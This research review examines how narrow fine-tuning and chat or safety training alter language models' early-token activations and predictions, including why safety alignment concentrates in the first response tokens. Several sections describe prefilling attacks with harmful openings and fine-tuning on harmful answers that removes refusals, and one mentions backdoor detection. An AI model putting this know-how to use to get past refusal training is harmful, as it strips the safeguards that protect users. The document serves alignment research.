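- Six learned from bad advice on medicine, money or extreme sports, which made them misbehave on other subjects too.
- Six learned to play a game in which they give hints about a secret word without saying it.
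- One learned from number sequences that gave it a liking for cats.

The method is called the Activation Difference Lens. The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 web texts, took the activations at the middle layer, and averaged the difference at each of the first five positions $j$:

$$\bar{\boldsymbol\delta}_j=\frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{n=1}^{10{,}000}\Big(\mathbf h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_n)-\mathbf h_j^{\text{original}}(x_n)\Big).$$

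Averaging over many texts largely removes the differences that depend on a particular text, leaving a shift that the fine-tuned model has regardless of the text. If the tokenizer begins every text with the same marker, nothing at that position varies between texts, because causal attention prevents later tokens from affecting it.

The average difference is a list of numbers, so the researchers used several tools to interpret it. One, Patchscope, gives the model a prompt of repeated words to set up a copying pattern. It then replaces the activation at the last token with a scaled version of the average difference and records which tokens the model predicts next. For the model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "options" and "investments". At the best position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training subject, depending on the kind of training and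 the original model.

The researchers also added the average difference to the model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat-loving model began writing about coffee for cat lovers.

### The agent test

Because researchers who know the answer can easily read too much into a list of words, Minder and colleagues had an AI agent based on GPT-5 work out from the results what the model's fine-tuning had been about. The agent saw the tokens for all five positions and, for 20 prompts, one answer with the difference added and one without. It could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. A second agent got normal answers to the same 20 prompts but no information from the activations. Another model graded both agents' descriptions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 meant the agent had found the broad subject, and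 higher grades required details.

| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| with activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| with activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| without them | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent thus learned more from a few tokens of unrelated text than from asking the models 50 questions. The secret-word models were an exception. Their replies openly reveal that they are playing the game, so the agent without activation data did very well on them. A grade of 2 is also a low standard, and even the best agent usually missed the details.

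The trace extends beyond the first five tokens. The researchers checked positions up to the 128th in three small models fine-tuned on false facts. The most informative position varied by model. Later positions generally carried less information, but still some. This decline was much more gradual than the drop in KL divergence after a refusal opening.

### Why the trace appears, and what removes it

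Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. Every training document for the cake model is about cakes, so the model can reduce its error by representing cakes all the time, whatever the text. To test this, they removed the shift along the average difference and left the rest of the fine-tuned activation alone:

$$\tilde{\mathbf h}=\mathbf P\,\mathbf h^{\text{original}}+(\mathbf I-\mathbf P)\,\mathbf h^{\text{tuned}},\qquad \mathbf P=\frac{\bar{\boldsymbol\delta}\,\bar{\boldsymbol\delta}^{\top}}{\|\bar{\boldsymbol\delta}\|^2}.$$

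If the suspicion is right, the replacement should make the model worse at predicting its fine-tuning documents and better at predicting ordinary text. Both happened in a Qwen and a Llama model. In Gemma 3 1B, predictions of the fine-tuning documents got worse, but predictions of ordinary text also got slightly worse. The researchers attribute the decline on ordinary text to larger overall changes in that model, which make any such replacement disruptive.

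A more varied training set should then weaken the trace. This was tested by mixing 40,000 false-fact documents with varying amounts of ordinary pretraining text. Adding one ordinary document for every ten false-fact documents reduced the trace considerably. With equal amounts, the agent no longer reliably identified even the broad subject. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest addition of ordinary text brought the trace down to the baseline, but that model also learned the false facts less well. The other two models showed a much smaller reduction in learning.

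By the same reasoning, chat training should leave little trace of this kind because it covers a wide range of subjects. The researchers tested this on the base and chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B and found no clear trace, except at one position in Qwen, where seven Chinese phrases such as "under the condition" counted as relevant to chat. Models fine-tuned on images of food, medicine or land seen from above fell in between, with faint traces that sometimes let the agent identify the subject.

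That result isn't evidence that chat training leaves early activations unchanged. The method detects constant shifts that a few words can express, and "being a helpful assistant" may not be one. The web texts also contained no chat template, so the test would mostly miss features like the chat-only latents in Gemma 2 2B that fire mainly on template tokens.

Minder and colleagues conclude that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor stand-ins for chat models, so findings about where narrow training leaves traces can't be assumed to hold for chat training. In one test they compared fine-tuned chat models with the base model, which meant the difference also included all of the chat training. The agent still identified the false facts about as well as before. Training on a few tens of thousands of documents about one subject had left traces that were easier to read than those of the entire chat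 training.

### Later uses of the method

Researchers still use the first five tokens to find out what a model was trained on. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (November 2026), a paper on detecting backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off), applies the Activation Difference Lens at every layer. This takes little compute because causal attention lets the program leave out everything after the fifth token.

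Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, connect these traces to the chat template. A natural language autoencoder consists of two trained models. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. The researchers gave the autoencoder the difference between the activations of a secret-word model and those of its original. They tested 20 secret-word models for each of four chat models, and the autoencoder named the secret word for most of them.

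The most informative positions came before the user's message, among the opening template tokens and the words of a short system prompt. The fine-tuned model didn't have to generate anything, and the user's message made no difference.

These positions can only hold information that is the same for every request, such as a secret word, unlike the post-instruction tokens that matter for refusal. They are also the first tokens in the text, where traces were strongest in the web-page experiments, which used no template. So we can't tell from this result whether the secret word is easiest to read there because of the template or because those tokens come first.

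## How much of the pattern comes from the way it is measured?

Base and chat activations may differ at the template simply because the base model was never trained on the template's markers. If a marker never occurs in the training text, training does little to shape its starting vector, and what the layers compute from that vector may not mean anything. The chat model's activations at the same position would then look very different, even if chat training had stored nothing there.

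The choice of template affects the crosscoder results. Minder and colleagues gave both Gemma models the official template, and 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on its tokens. If the base model can make little use of those tokens, any information the chat model represents there will look chat-only, even if the base model would represent the same information at a more familiar boundary, such as the colon after "Assistant".

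This weakness is more serious in the template test. The baseline there feeds the base model's activations into the chat model's upper layers at every token. If those activations are close to noise at the markers, they make the baseline's predictions worse. Replacing them with the chat model's activations will then improve the predictions even if the chat activations hold no information about the request, so some of the improvement may come only from removing the noise.

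The problem doesn't affect the refusal experiments, because they compare different requests within one chat model. It also doesn't affect the curve from Lin and colleagues, because they gave the base model a plain layout with headings.

### Chat formatting in recent base models

A base model may or may not have seen a given chat marker during pretraining. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), a study of under-trained tokens, found untrained special tokens in many models. But some tokens that should have been untrained, such as the one for masking a word, had apparently appeared in the training text. They probably came from code and online guides that mention these tokens, because some tokenizers convert the written name of a special token into the token itself. Chat markers could get into pretraining the same way.

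Developers also choose the format of instruction data deliberately. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes an experiment during midtraining, a late stage of pretraining on selected data. The developers trained on the same instruction data in different formats and compared scores on GSM8K and CruxEval, a test of reasoning about code.

| Format of the instruction data | GSM8K | CruxEval |
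|---|---|---|
| no chat template | 49.43 | 32.89 |
| chat template with special tokens | 0 | 18.91 |
| chat template with ordinary text in their place | 46.02 | 29.65 |

The models could still do arithmetic, but they had learned to print the special tokens in their answers, which mostly broke the software that extracts answers for scoring. The developers therefore removed the template and its tokens and used line breaks to separate requests from replies. An Olmo 3 base model was trained on plenty of instructions and worked reasoning, but not in the chat format.

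Qwen, Alibaba's model team, made the opposite choice for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base in February 2026. According to the model card, the team trained the control tokens, including the markers that open and close a turn, so that users can fine-tune the model efficiently with the official template. The card doesn't describe the text used for this training, so the base model may have learned only the markers or also a good deal of assistant behaviour.

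Layout can greatly affect how a base model responds. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six base models 500 mathematics questions and checked whether each model answered or just continued the text. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with a suitable template, while the Qwen2.5 models answered every time without one. They then measured the average accuracy of two Qwen2.5 mathematics models on five benchmarks.

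| Input | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| the question alone | 33.1% | 38.2% |
| Qwen's chat template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| four worked examples, then the question | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| a written description of a user and an assistant, with tags for reasoning | 7.9% | 0.0% |

Liu and colleagues suspect that pretraining included questions joined directly to their answers. The layout in the last row complicates the lesson from *Olmo 3*, because it consists of ordinary words and tags yet did the most damage. So switching to plain text doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, and no single layout is neutral for all base models.

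Unfamiliar formatting makes the base and chat models look more different than they are, and chat text in pretraining makes them look more alike. Both errors should be largest at the template and the first response token, where the base model's only context is the request and the layout.

The obvious control is to repeat the crosscoder and the template test on a pair whose base model already has trained vectors for the template tokens, such as Qwen3.5. Another is to train only the template tokens' vectors in the base Gemma model on chat text. This could still teach the model a little about how assistants talk, but much less than full chat training would.

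### A crosscoder without the official template

One existing comparison of the Gemma 2 2B models avoids the unfamiliar markers. In *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, Kissane and colleagues formatted conversations for both models with the plain labels "User:" and "Assistant:", because the official template often broke the base model. They decided against giving the official template to the chat model alone, since the two models would then have seen different tokens before the same text. They also left out the beginning-of-sequence marker, whose activations tend to be unusually large.

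They weren't sure the plain layout was the right choice, because some chat-specific features may fire mostly on the control tokens, and plain labels would miss these. Using plain labels to remove the artefact could therefore also remove part of the real effect.

The researchers trained the crosscoder, which had 16,384 latents, on 400 million tokens, half from a general text collection and half from chats. About 225 latents (1.4%) were specific to the chat model and about 60 to the base model. In the L1 crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained with the official template, 4.3% of latents were chat-specific. The template may account for some of that gap, but the two crosscoders also differ in size and training text.

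One chat-specific latent, number 2325, fires at the end of an instruction, often just before the reply starts. This is the best evidence that the two models differ at the boundary between request and reply even when the words there are familiar to both, but it isn't strong. The researchers looked at only a handful of latents and picked the most interesting ones, and Minder and colleagues found signs of the L1 faults in the crosscoders that Kissane and colleagues trained.

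A base-specific latent, number 12698, weakens the case further. It seems to fire when the assistant begins its reply, almost the same place as the chat-only latent. Kissane and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may need to delete older representations of dialogue and replace them. But the L1 penalty also produces a chat-only latent and a base-only latent with similar triggers when it splits a shared feature in two. Comparing the directions of the two decoder vectors would help distinguish these explanations. A better test would be to train a BatchTopK crosscoder on the plain layout and count how many chat-only latents fire mainly on the labels and line breaks between the speakers.

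### The writer of the scored text

In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, the base model continues the chat model's polished reply. In the experiment by Qi and colleagues, the chat model continues a harmful answer. In both cases, a model is continuing an opening that it might rarely have produced itself.

Forcing the two models through the same text could therefore cause some of the decline. Several further measurements test how much.

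Minder and colleagues repeated their hybrid test on 700,000 tokens of LMSYS-Chat, a collection of conversations whose replies the Gemma chat model hadn't written. They found the same trends, with much higher divergence over response tokens 2 to 10 than over full responses. So the early concentration isn't limited to replies the model wrote itself. But these replies still read like an assistant's, and the hybrid test doesn't compare the complete models.

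Qi and colleagues provide something closer to a positive control, although they built it for another purpose. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat further on 256 harmful requests. Half of the training replies were ordinary refusals, and the other half began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before switching to a refusal. On the harmful answers used in the original experiment, the new model diverged from the base model much more at later tokens than the original chat model did. KL divergence can therefore detect a late difference on this text, so the original chat model's curve falls because its predictions move closer to the base model's.

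The same researchers also fine-tuned the original chat model on 100 harmful examples and compared the two models, this time on the fine-tuned model's own answers to harmful requests. The divergence was again largest over the first few tokens. Both are versions of a chat model, so this isn't a base–chat comparison, but it shows an early peak on text sampled from one of the models being compared.

This evidence doesn't cover replies written by the base model. The Qwen Pilot Team's token swaps give a hint for mathematics training, where the share of tokens changed with DAPO was fairly similar whichever model was the default writer. The result could be quite different for chat training. Given a base model's rambling text, a chat model would probably put a high probability on ending its turn long before the base model stopped, so large differences could appear late in the reply. Scoring base-written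 replies would take little compute and is the most important control to add for the claim about later tokens.

### One decision on one token

The most important distortion comes from the mathematics of KL divergence, and changing the text doesn't remove it. Write $P$ for the chat model, $Q$ for the base model and $x=(x_1,\dots,x_T)$ for a whole reply. Each model's probability for the reply is a product of its next-token probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum:

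$$\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln\frac{P(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{Q(x_t\mid x_{<t})}.$$

Averaging both sides over replies sampled from $P$ turns the left side into the KL divergence over whole replies. Each term on the right becomes the average divergence at one position, which can be seen by averaging over $x_t$ first, with the earlier tokens held fixed. This identity is the chain rule for KL divergence, and it is the basis of the KL "budget". It counts each disagreement at the position where it first appears in the text.

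An invented example makes the consequence plain. Suppose that, for some harmful request, a base model refuses with probability 0.3 and the chat model with probability 0.98. Every refusal opens with "I" and every other reply with "Sure", and after the first token the two models continue in exactly the same way. The divergence at token 1 is

$$0.98\ln\frac{0.98}{0.3}+0.02\ln\frac{0.02}{0.7}\approx 1.160-0.071\approx 1.09\text{ nats}.$$

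From token 2 onward, $P(x_t\mid x_{<t})=Q(x_t\mid x_{<t})$, so every later divergence term is zero and the curve is a spike at the first token followed by a flat line. Yet the chat model's probability of refusing is 0.68 higher than the base model's. Over 1,000 attempts, it would refuse about 680 more times, and those replies would differ from beginning to end.

The flat line means only that the models agree when given the same first token. Suppose refusals always continue with "cannot" and other replies with a comma. The chat model then writes "cannot" as its second token 98% of the time, and the base model 30%. Comparing those overall frequencies gives another 1.09 nats at token 2, where the per-position curve is zero.

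Wording alone can move the spike. If the refusal rates stayed the same but half of the replies that comply also began with "I", as in "I can help", the first token would be less informative about whether a reply refuses. The second token would be needed to tell the two kinds of reply apart.

| Openings in the example | KL at token 1 | KL at token 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| refusals open with "I", all others with "Sure" | 1.09 | 0 | 1.09 |
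| half of the others also open with "I" | 0.38 | 0.71 | 1.09 |

Nearly two thirds of the divergence has moved to token 2, although the models refuse exactly as often as before. The position of a peak depends on where the decision becomes visible in the text, which may be well after the model's activations have determined it.

The height of the peak is also a poor guide to importance. Even a chat model that always refused would reach only $\ln(1/0.3)\approx 1.20$ nats here. A chat model that always opened with "Great", where the base model did so once in a hundred replies, would reach $\ln 100\approx 4.6$ nats, even if the substance of its replies were unchanged.

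Real models don't fit the example perfectly. In the prefilling test by Qi and colleagues, some of the base Llama 2 model's replies were harmful even after the opening "I apologize", while none of the chat model's were, so the two models continued differently from the same opening. The early peak in the curves of Qi and Lin is therefore partly a real concentration and partly an effect of the chain rule, and the curves don't show how much each contributes. Two other measurements can help. One is to let each model write its own replies and compare the outcomes, such as refusal rates. The other is to give both models the same opening and compare what follows, as in the prefilling test.

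### Averages by position

A curve of average divergence is also misleading about where most of the difference is, because the opening is a small part of a reply. In the hybrid baseline of Minder and colleagues, the nine early tokens would hold only about a tenth of the summed divergence in a 300-token reply, despite their high average. The rest would be spread thinly or found in scattered peaks. Averaging flattens these peaks because they come at different positions in different replies, but it preserves the high divergence of the opening, which always starts at position 1. Counting the positions in each reply where divergence exceeds a fixed threshold, and plotting where they fall, would avoid this.

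Position is also mixed up with word choice. Replies begin with a small set of words, and those may be the words that chat training changed wherever they occur. Base models are also less certain at the start of a reply, which by itself raises the divergence there. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for separating position from word choice. The paper compares Qwen3-0.6B with itself under an added instruction to refuse. It calls the model without the instruction the "base", but that model has already had chat and reasoning training, so the comparison is not between a base model and a chat model.

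They sampled 500 replies to harmful prompts without the added instruction. At each position, they averaged the KL divergences in both directions between the model with the instruction and the model without it. The divergence was highest over the first 10 response tokens and decayed after position 30.

To separate the two factors, let $K_{n,t}$ be the divergence at position $t$ of reply $n$, and $\bar K_t$ its average over all replies. For a token $v$ that occurs at the places in the set $O_v$, the decomposition is

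$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{|O_v|}\sum_{(n,t)\in O_v}K_{n,t}}_{\text{average for the token}}=\underbrace{\frac{1}{|O_v|}\sum_{(n,t)\in O_v}\bar K_t}_{\text{position baseline}}+\;r_v.$$

The baseline is the value expected from the token's positions alone, and the residual $r_v$ is the excess associated with the token itself. For example, if "Sure" occurred only at position 1, where the overall average was 2 nats, and the average for "Sure" was 6 nats, the baseline would be 2 nats and the residual 4 nats.

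Fu and colleagues applied this to the ten tokens with the highest average divergence among those that occurred at least 15 times. These tokens included openers that signal compliance, such as "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", and formatting such as "Title" and the asterisks for bold type. For these tokens, the residual was larger than the position baseline. The early peak therefore averages over very different cases, and a token's identity predicts its divergence much better than its early position does.

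Choosing the ten highest tokens favours large residuals, so the result is less clear than it looks. A subtler problem is that the divergence at a position depends on the text before it, not on the token the model then picks. At position 1 that text is just the prompt, so a large residual for "Sure" there describes the prompts that lead this model to say "Sure". The method therefore separates the effect of position from that of word choice, but it can't separate the effect of word choice from that of the request.

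Researchers could apply the same decomposition to a base model and its chat version. The word lists from Lin and colleagues suggest that both factors would matter, since some words shift at the start of replies and others near the end. A good test would compare the same word at early and late positions where the base model is about equally uncertain.

### Findings that survive

The early peak in the difference between the base and chat models' predictions is real. It appears on the chat model's own replies, on harmful answers from another model, and when the prompt has a layout the base model can handle. The later part of the curve also rises when researchers train a model to refuse late in a reply. But the peak's height and position depend partly on wording, so they don't measure how much of a chat model's behaviour was changed by training.

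After the opening, the two models usually make similar predictions for the next token when given the same reply so far. This is narrower than the companion claim that the models are nearly the same after the opening, which is too broad. Most of the summed divergence may still come after the first ten tokens, and nobody has charted the comparison on text that a base model wrote.

For activations, the strongest result is that the post-instruction tokens of several chat models carry information about the request, and that this information affects refusal. That experiment used no base model, so an unfamiliar template can't have produced the result. The 40% figure from the Gemma crosscoder is a much less reliable measure of what chat training added. The chat-only latents on template tokens do respond to the content of requests, which noise in the base model can't explain. But calling them chat-only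 assumes that the base model's unfamiliarity with the template didn't keep it from representing the same content. The figure could be too high by an unknown amount until someone repeats the analysis with a base model that was trained on the template.

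## Why would training change the first tokens most?

The chain rule explains part of the early peak, because a choice between refusing and answering adds to the divergence only where it first becomes visible. The chain rule doesn't explain why a chat model so often continues a harmful answer once it has begun. Qi and colleagues argue that standard safety training contains almost nothing that would teach the model to stop.

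In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates replies that people wrote, and people don't naturally write replies that start with harmful instructions and then refuse. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards or penalizes replies the model generates itself. As the model learns to open with a refusal, it produces fewer harmful openings, so it is penalized less often for continuing them. If it complies once in 1,000 attempts, the other 999 replies contain no example of what to do after a harmful opening.

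This is a good explanation of the curve on harmful answers, which a chat model rarely writes. It can't explain the similar curve from Lin and colleagues, who compared the models on the chat model's own replies. Training covers the late positions of such replies thoroughly, so something else must keep the predictions there close to the base model's.

The argument also fits direct preference optimization (DPO) less well. DPO trains on fixed pairs of preferred and rejected replies, and the rejected reply can be a complete harmful answer. The training data then includes the later tokens of harmful text, regardless of what the model itself would write.

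### Gradient size follows prediction error

Training adjusts the weights along the gradient, so tokens with large gradients have more influence on each update. Qi and colleagues measured loss and gradient size at each position while fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on harmful answers. Both were much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones.

In that experiment, the model was unlearning its refusals, which is the opposite of safety training. It had learned to give compliant openings very little probability, so a large error there is unsurprising. A base model learning to refuse may likewise show a large error on the first tokens of refusals, but the experiment didn't test that.

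The loss itself has no preference for early tokens. As *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) sets out, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss with respect to the score $z_k$ of vocabulary entry $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial z_k}=p_k-Q_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the model's probability for that entry and $Q_k$ is the target. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the target is 1 for the token in the training reply and 0 for all others. If the reply begins with "I" and the model gives "I" a probability of 0.2, the gradient on its score is −0.8. If a later token already has a probability of 0.95, the gradient is −0.05. Position appears nowhere in the formula. The length of the whole list of gradients at one position lies between $1-p$ and $\sqrt2\,(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the training token.

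Measurements on all the weights show much the same relation. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) found that a token's gradient in reinforcement learning was roughly proportional to $1-p$. In *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026), tokens with a probability below 0.2 produced a gradient about four times the size of the total gradient from all tokens, which is possible because gradients from different tokens partly cancel. Tokens with a probability above 0.8 produced a gradient half the size of the total. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in supervised fine-tuning on reasoning, where a small share of tokens, those with high loss, supplies most of the training signal and routine steps such as simple sums add little.

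The first tokens of a reply would then change most because the base model predicts them worst. Two findings fit this explanation. Yang and colleagues found that base models have the most plausible continuations at the start of a reply, and Fei and colleagues found that chat models differ from their base models mostly where the base model is uncertain.

### The theory of autoregressive consistency

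Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, developed this idea into a theorem. They assume that the base model becomes almost certain of the next token once a reply is far enough along. For a harmful request $x$ and a reply $y$, which can be a refusal or a harmful answer, there is for every $\epsilon>0$ a position $t_c$ such that

$$P_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1}\mid x,y_{\le t})>1-\epsilon\qquad\text{for all } t>t_c.$$

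They call this property autoregressive consistency. A model that has it carries on with whichever kind of reply has begun. The proof has three steps:

1. When one token has nearly all the probability, small changes in the scores barely change the probabilities. The matrix that describes this sensitivity has a norm below $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$.
2. If $C$ limits how strongly the scores depend on the weights, the gradient of a late prediction is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. Nearly the same limit applies to each late token's contribution to the loss gradient, in both supervised fine-tuning and DPO.
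3. One update therefore hardly changes the late predictions. The model is still nearly certain there, so the same reasoning applies to the next update, with a slightly larger $\epsilon$ each time.

After a fixed number of updates, the predictions for late tokens are still within a chosen tolerance of the base model's. The theorem applies to both refusals and harmful answers, so it could explain both curves, which the missing-signal argument explains only in part.

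The experiment in the paper tests only the assumption. Lyu and colleagues took 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and measured the probability that the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B assigned to each next token. This probability rose sharply after the first positions and levelled off at around 0.5. They describe this as support for a "soft" version of the assumption, since many wordings are possible in ordinary prose.

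The bound is uninformative at a probability of 0.5, because with $\epsilon=0.5$ the limit $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ equals 1, and the norm is below 1 for any distribution. The formula for the loss gradient gives a better estimate. If late tokens have an average probability of 0.5, the norm of their gradient with respect to the scores averages at least 0.5, while an early token's can't exceed $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. At the start of supervised fine-tuning, an early token's gradient is therefore less than three times as large as a late one's on average. A typical refusal also has far more late tokens than early ones. One that Qi and colleagues quote from Llama 2 7B Chat runs to 325 tokens. The imbalance could grow as the model learns the stock wording of refusals, but neither the theorem nor the experiment shows by how much.

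The theorem also requires the total change in the weights to be small. If late predictions may move by at most 0.01, and early scores are no more sensitive to the weights than late ones, the limit on the weight change also keeps early predictions within about 0.15 of the base model's. That is much too little to raise the probability of a refusal opening from 0.3 to 0.98. Lyu and colleagues assume that training succeeds at the early positions, so the theorem doesn't show that a model can learn to refuse while staying within this limit.

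It is still plausible that training changes the first tokens most, because a base model that continues a refusal well needs little correction after the opening. But the proof covers a more extreme case than occurs in real models, and the paper doesn't measure gradients by token position.

### The "incomplete learning" account

Bach and colleagues make a stronger claim, that early positions get larger gradients because of how autoregressive training works. They give two mechanisms:

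- Computational path length: later tokens depend on longer contexts, and the gradient weakens as it passes through more complicated attention computations.
- Context dependency asymmetry: early tokens affect all later predictions, so they receive gradients from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes mainly to its own.

Neither claim follows from the loss, which weights all positions equally. A longer context also doesn't mean a longer path through a transformer, because every prediction passes through the same number of layers and attention can reach the first token of a reply as directly as the most recent one. The first mechanism therefore works only if something else makes the signal fade with distance.

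Activations at early tokens receive extra gradients from the losses at later tokens, which train those activations to help with later predictions. This needn't change what the model predicts at the early tokens. The model also uses the same weights at every position, so it has no separate "early" weights for the extra gradients to train.

Bach and colleagues define gradient size by position but don't report measuring it. Their evidence is indirect, consisting of the falling KL curve, the tokens that the base model still favours over the chat model, and an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. At each step of a reply, they lowered the scores of the tokens the base model favoured, in proportion to the difference between the two models. When the reply started with four tokens of a harmful answer, this reduced the share of harmful outcomes from 47.5% to 0.2%. Scores on general benchmarks changed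 little. Pushing a chat model further from its base model clearly changes its behaviour late in a reply, but this would work whatever had kept the late predictions close to the base model's, so it isn't evidence that weak gradients did.

If the model does learn less from late tokens, the most likely reason is that the base model already predicts them better. That would make this explanation a version of autoregressive consistency.

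### Training on whole replies

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, starts from reinforcement learning, where the model gets one score for a whole reply. In this analysis, training minimises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb E_{y\sim P}[\mathrm{Harm}(y)]+\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_{\text{base}}),$$

where $\mathrm{Harm}$ is a score from 0 to 1 and $\lambda$ sets how heavily harm counts against drifting from the base model. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm given the first $t$ tokens. The gradient of expected harm is then

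$$\nabla_\theta\mathbb E[\mathrm{Harm}]=\sum_t\mathbb E_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\nabla_\theta\ln P(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

The covariance at a position is zero if every possible next token leads to the same expected harm. Young calls the last position at which the next token can still change the expected harm the "harm horizon". Positions after it contribute nothing to the gradient of harm, however long training lasts.

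The penalty for drifting reinforces this. If the model could represent any distribution, the best one would reweight each whole reply by $e^{-\lambda\,\mathrm{Harm}(y)}$. At a single position this gives

$$P^*(y_t\mid y_{<t})=P_{\text{base}}(y_t\mid y_{<t})\,\frac{\mathbb E_{\text{base}}[e^{-\lambda\,\mathrm{Harm}}\mid y_{\le t}]}{\mathbb E_{\text{base}}[e^{-\lambda\,\mathrm{Harm}}\mid y_{<t}]}.$$

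Once the earlier tokens determine the harm, the fraction equals 1 and the best prediction is the same as the base model's. In the earlier invented example, "I" always leads to a refusal and "Sure" always leads to a harmful answer. A $\lambda$ of about 4.7 raises the probability of refusing from 0.3 to 0.98 and changes nothing after the first token. A shallow change is optimal under this objective because any later change would add to the penalty without reducing harm.

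The first token of a real reply doesn't fully determine whether the reply is harmful. Young measures how much each token determines by the average squared change in expected harm, $I_t=\mathbb E[(h_t-h_{t-1})^2]$, and these terms add up to the total variance of harm. If a reply starts with "Sure" 70% of the time and "I" otherwise, and these lead to a harmful answer 90% and 10% of the time respectively, the first token accounts for about 60% of the variance. Later tokens account for the other 40%, so they would get a training signal too. The prefilling test by Qi and colleagues shows that this matters in practice, because a base model sometimes goes on to give a harmful answer even after "I apologize".

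Young's conclusion that standard objectives can't produce deep alignment therefore holds only where the opening completely settles the outcome. Young's paper contains no experiments. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues offer some support from preference data. (The first author is not the Qi of the prefilling test.) They cut off the replies in preference data at various points, trained models on the shortened replies, and concluded that the signal marking a reply as preferred is often concentrated in its early tokens.

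Making refusals more likely at the first token changes weights that also produce every later prediction, so it can alter those predictions as a side effect. Young therefore expects late divergence to be above zero in real models but to add almost no ability to return to a refusal. The proof doesn't rule out that training for the opening also teaches the model to recover later. It shows only that late changes are unrelated to harm, which is true by definition once the harm is determined.

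Training can substantially change predictions late in a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much less probable safety training made each token of unsafe replies. At positions 20 to 100, the average log-probability was 3.3 lower even with the baseline method, a factor of about 27 in probability. With training in stages, it was 9.0 lower, and those models also recovered better from harmful openings.

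### Why template tokens might gather the decision

None of these theories deals with the post-instruction tokens, where several chat models hold information about harm and refusal. Leong and colleagues suggest that safety training uses these tokens as a shortcut because they are conveniently placed. Their experiments show that the models rely on the template, but not why training made them rely on it.

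The architecture explains part of this. The model predicts the first response token from the activation at the last post-instruction token, so by the final layer that activation must reflect any choice to open with "I cannot". Activations at the earlier post-instruction tokens don't have to contain anything about that choice, so their role in the patching experiment needs another explanation.

One likely reason is that the template tokens are the same in every conversation. Requests end in many different words, and a full stop doesn't always mark the end, but the end-of-turn marker always means that the request is complete. The model can learn a single rule for what to look up at that marker, where causal attention lets it attend to the whole request.

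Another possible reason is that the model needs these tokens for little else. The next template token is always the same, so predicting it takes almost no capacity, and fine-tuning usually scores only the reply. Any gradient that reaches the earlier post-instruction tokens then comes from response tokens that attend to them, directly or through other positions. The asymmetry that Bach and colleagues describe could matter here, with training pushing the model to store in the template tokens whatever helps with the rest of the reply. None of these papers tests this hypothesis.

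*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) proposes a different kind of shortcut. It argues that chat formatting is a simple cue that often accompanies refusals in safety data, and that models learn such cues before they learn to recognise harmful intent. The template alone can't explain refusals, because harmless requests have it too. It could become a misleading cue if the safety examples used the template and the other training data didn't. Otherwise, the model more likely stores its assessment of the request at the template tokens than treats the template as a reason to refuse.

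Two findings suggest that the tokens themselves matter. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the assistant header, the template tokens that introduce the model's turn, into the middle of replies. The model's assessment of safety was much easier to read from the inserted header than from the generated text around it, so these tokens can gather such information even far from the request. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that template tokens also hold meaning in image generators that take their prompts in a chat format, so refusal can hardly be the only reason templates are useful for storing information. The paper leaves open why template tokens come to store it.

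### Predictions that separate the explanations

All four explanations of the early peak predict that the difference will be largest at the start of an ordinary refusal, but they make different predictions about what would move the peak.

| Explanation | What should increase the difference at later tokens | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| missing training signal | replies that refuse after a harmful beginning | such training increased late divergence in Llama 2 7B Chat |
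| prediction error, including autoregressive consistency | replies whose later tokens the base model predicts badly | fine-tuning on another model's reasoning changed predictions throughout the response |
| outcome settled early | a format in which the model decides later | divergence peaked near the decision token in *ShallowDefend* |
| position itself | extra weight on later tokens | no comparison at equal prediction error |

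The result from *ShallowDefend* is the hardest to explain by early position alone. Overwriting the models' decision to help or refuse could make the reply safer or less safe, so the decision token affects what follows. Young's analysis predicts a peak at that token. Prediction error could also produce the peak if the decision token was the hardest one to predict.

The result for Llama 2 7B Chat is also ambiguous. Refusals that begin in the middle of a harmful answer supply the missing examples, but the base model also gives them very low probability, so they would produce a large gradient whichever explanation is right.

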